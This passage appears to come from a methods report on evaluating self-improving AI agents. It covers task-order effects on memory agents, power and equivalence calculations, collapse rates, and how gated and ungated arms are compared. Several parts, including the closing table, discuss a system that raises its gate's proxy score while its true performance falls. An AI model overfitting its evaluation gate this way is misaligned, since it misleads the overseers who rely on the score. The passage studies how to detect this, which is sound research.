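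The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the usual order on WebArena, one of the three collections, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). In random orders, the success rate with ReasoningBank was on average 4.5 points lower than without memory. The usual order puts many easy tasks first, which may help the agent build up good notes before it reaches the harder ones.

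That order could also make an agent seem to get worse when it hadn't. In some parts of the benchmark, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks and on fewer than 40% after task 150, although it hadn't learned or forgotten anything. Someone who tested only a learning agent would see its success rate halve and might blame the learning.

Gates may not prevent the losses seen in random order. Agent Workflow Memory had a kind of external sample gate, since it saved procedures only from attempts that had really succeeded. In one random order, its success rate was still 5.7 points lower than without memory. A lesson drawn from a successful attempt may not help with the next task. Ye and colleagues removed 31% of ReasoningBank's loss in random orders by giving its note-writer the scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions.

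A long comparison should include several task orders and use each one in every arm. If run 4 of both the gated and ungated arms receives the same tasks in the same order, an unlucky order affects both, and the difference between them is easier to measure. The arms should also have equal numbers of runs. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* ran its full method and its version without gates three times each, but its other variants only once.

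### How many rounds and how many runs

Suppose the agent's true score falls by 0.1 points a round, and each test uses 500 fresh questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.05 points for one score and 2.90 points for the difference between two scores.

An experiment with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the effect must be about 2.80 standard errors to reach that power (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power). The standard error here is 2.90 points, so the agent must lose 2.80 × 2.90 = 8.1 points before a comparison of its first and last versions has an 80% chance of detecting the loss. At 0.1 points a round, that takes about 81 rounds.

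Fitting a straight line uses the scores in between as well. With T equally spaced tests, the standard error of the slope is

2.05 / √(T(T² − 1) / 12).

This falls to about 0.036 points a round when T is 34, which is small enough to detect a slope of 0.1. The line therefore needs about 34 rounds if the errors in different rounds are independent.

The line also uses 34 × 500 = 17,000 questions. If the decline is steady, it is more efficient to ask half of those questions at the start and half at the end:

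| Method | Questions | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| First and last versions, different questions | 500 each | 81 |
| First and last versions, same questions | 500 | 43 |
| Line through every round | 500 per round | 34 |
| First and last versions, different questions | 8,500 each | 20 |

The second row assumes that one version is right and the other wrong on 12% of questions, the typical figure in Singh's comparisons of compressed models. A system that has rewritten itself for 40 rounds may differ more from its original. The design in the last row is the fastest but could miss a rise followed by a fall. A sensible compromise is to run large tests at the start, the middle and the planned end, with small ones in between to show the shape of the curve.

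All four figures assume that the true score falls in a straight line. In real runs it also moves up and down at random, for example when one agent happens to pick up a bad habit. Suppose these random movements are about 0.5 points a round, on top of any trend. They accumulate, so after 50 rounds the true score of a single run is typically 0.5 × √50 = 3.5 points away from where the trend alone would have taken it. Even with perfect tests, detecting a trend of −0.1 points a round from a single run would then take about 196 rounds.

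A straight-line fit becomes misleading here because its standard error is calculated as if each round's error were independent, but a run that has wandered downwards tends to stay low. With this much wandering, a line fitted to 34 rounds would show a significant rise or fall in nearly half of all runs from an arm with no general trend. A fall in such a run is real, but it is little help in predicting the next run.

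More questions can't solve this, because the variation lies between runs. The number of runs needed per arm is about

2 × 2.80² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the final scores and d is the gap between arms to be detected. For a 5-point gap, with s = 3.5, this gives about 8 runs per arm. If the experimenters test each final version on only 500 questions, the test noise raises the number to about 11. A 3-point gap needs about 22 runs per arm even with perfect tests. With three runs per arm, the experiment would reliably detect only gaps of 8 points or more.

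Six arms with eight runs each make 48 runs of 50 rounds. If that takes too much compute, the frozen, ungated, random and external arms are enough to answer the main question. The frozen arm needs no training. Dropping the self-gate or reset arm would be better than reducing the number of runs per arm.

### Why "no significant decline" is not stability

Suppose an agent scores 70% on 500 questions at the start and 66% on 500 different questions at the end. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −10 to +2 points. The interval includes zero, so the decline is not statistically significant, but the interval also includes a loss of nearly ten points. A smaller test would give a wider interval, so if "no significant decline" counted as stability, a worse test would be more likely to find a declining system stable.

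An equivalence test starts by assuming that the change is larger than the margin, and accepts stability only if the data rule that out. For a 5% limit on false claims of stability, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin, because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. Improvement in a self-improving system is welcome, so it is often enough to use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the lower end of the interval is above the largest tolerable loss.

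Eight runs of 50 rounds each might show an average change of −1 point, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. The 90% interval for the average change is then about −3.4 to +1.4. With a margin of 5 points, the arm counts as stable over 50 rounds. With a margin of 2 points, the result is undecided, because the data are compatible with both a harmless loss and an unacceptable one. If the whole interval lay below −5, the arm would have declined by more than the 5-point margin.

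*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data can support, instead of a yes-or-no result for a single margin. In the example, that margin would be 3.4 points. Readers with different needs can then judge the result. The experimenters should still publish the margin they chose in advance.

For two particular versions tested on the same questions, Singh gives the number of questions as

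n = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × q) / m²,

where q is the share of questions on which only one of the versions is right and m is the margin. With q = 12% and a margin of 2 points, n is 1,855. Two unrelated sets of questions would need about four times as many. Halving the margin to 1 point also takes four times as many.

Singh says this number of questions gives an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good versions are equivalent. That is correct for the one-sided non-inferiority test, but the chance is only 60% in the two-sided test because the estimate can miss in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% chance but raises the number of questions to about 2,570. If the new version is truly 1 point worse, only 1 point of the margin is left, and the one-sided test needs about 7,400 questions.

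Few published claims of equivalence meet the first requirement, a numerical margin set in advance. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found none with such a margin.

Collapse needs a separate calculation, because the average can look acceptable when most runs are fine and a few fail completely. If the true chance of collapse is r, the chance of seeing no collapse in ten runs is (1 − r)¹⁰. This is 5% when r is 26%, so ten clean runs are compatible with a collapse rate of about one in four, and five clean runs are compatible with a rate of 45%. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same 5% threshold takes 59 runs without a collapse.

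A small number of runs is just as uninformative when a collapse does happen. In an early version of Lin's experiment, the average collapse rate over three runs was 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 57.7%. Those are the figures for one run that always collapsed and two that never did. On that evidence, the true share of runs that collapse could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

### Reading the pattern

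The comparison between the external gate and the random gate is the most informative. If both accept ten changes and the external gate's system ends up better, the external gate is selecting changes better than chance. If the two systems perform equally well, within a margin fixed in advance, the external gate's benefit comes from reducing the number of changes. In practice, the external gate is likely to both reduce the number of changes and select them somewhat better than chance.

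When Yi and colleagues simulated systems with and without a well-chosen gate, only the ungated system got worse, even with randomly generated inputs. But in a short experiment, a very slow decline in the gated system would look like no decline.

If neither arm declines, the first thing to check is whether anything changed. ZayxShawn found that both a greedy gate and a stricter one accepted almost no changes when the model was already close to the best score its prompt could produce. Gao and colleagues tested one statistical gate that never accepted an update, so it was among their best when judged only by the largest fall from an earlier peak.

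That measure is also sensitive to noise. Even if an agent's true score never changed, the largest apparent fall from an earlier peak would be roughly 8 points over 30 rounds, each with its own 500-question test. Such a fall is less likely to appear in an arm where the agent rarely changes and experimenters don't retest unchanged versions.

If the gate's score rises while the audit score falls, the cause may be luck or a badly chosen measurement. Testing the system on new questions of the same type as the gate's can show which. If the score drops back, the system had been lucky or had adapted to the gate's particular questions. If it stays high, the system has improved at what the gate measures, but the gate is measuring the wrong thing.

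The other two arms help locate a problem. If the self-gated system does well at first and then starts to lose as much per accepted update as the random one, its judgement has stopped helping. If periodic resets work as well as the external gate, much of the harm comes from accumulated changes.

| Hypothesis | No gate | External gate | External gate compared with random gate, per accepted update | Gate's own score |
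|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ungated system declines | Falls by more than the margin | Stays within the margin or improves | Better | Holds or rises along with the true score |
| Both decline at different speeds | Falls by more than the margin | Also falls by more than the margin, but later | Usually better | May rise at first, then falls or stops tracking the true score |
| The gate merely slows change | Falls | Falls more slowly in each round | The same | May rise through lucky acceptances |
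| Neither declines | Stays within the margin or improves | Stays within the margin or improves | The same or better, if the system accepted enough changes to tell | Holds or rises along with the true score |
| The proxy score rises while the true score falls | May fall or hold | Falls | The same or worse | Rises |
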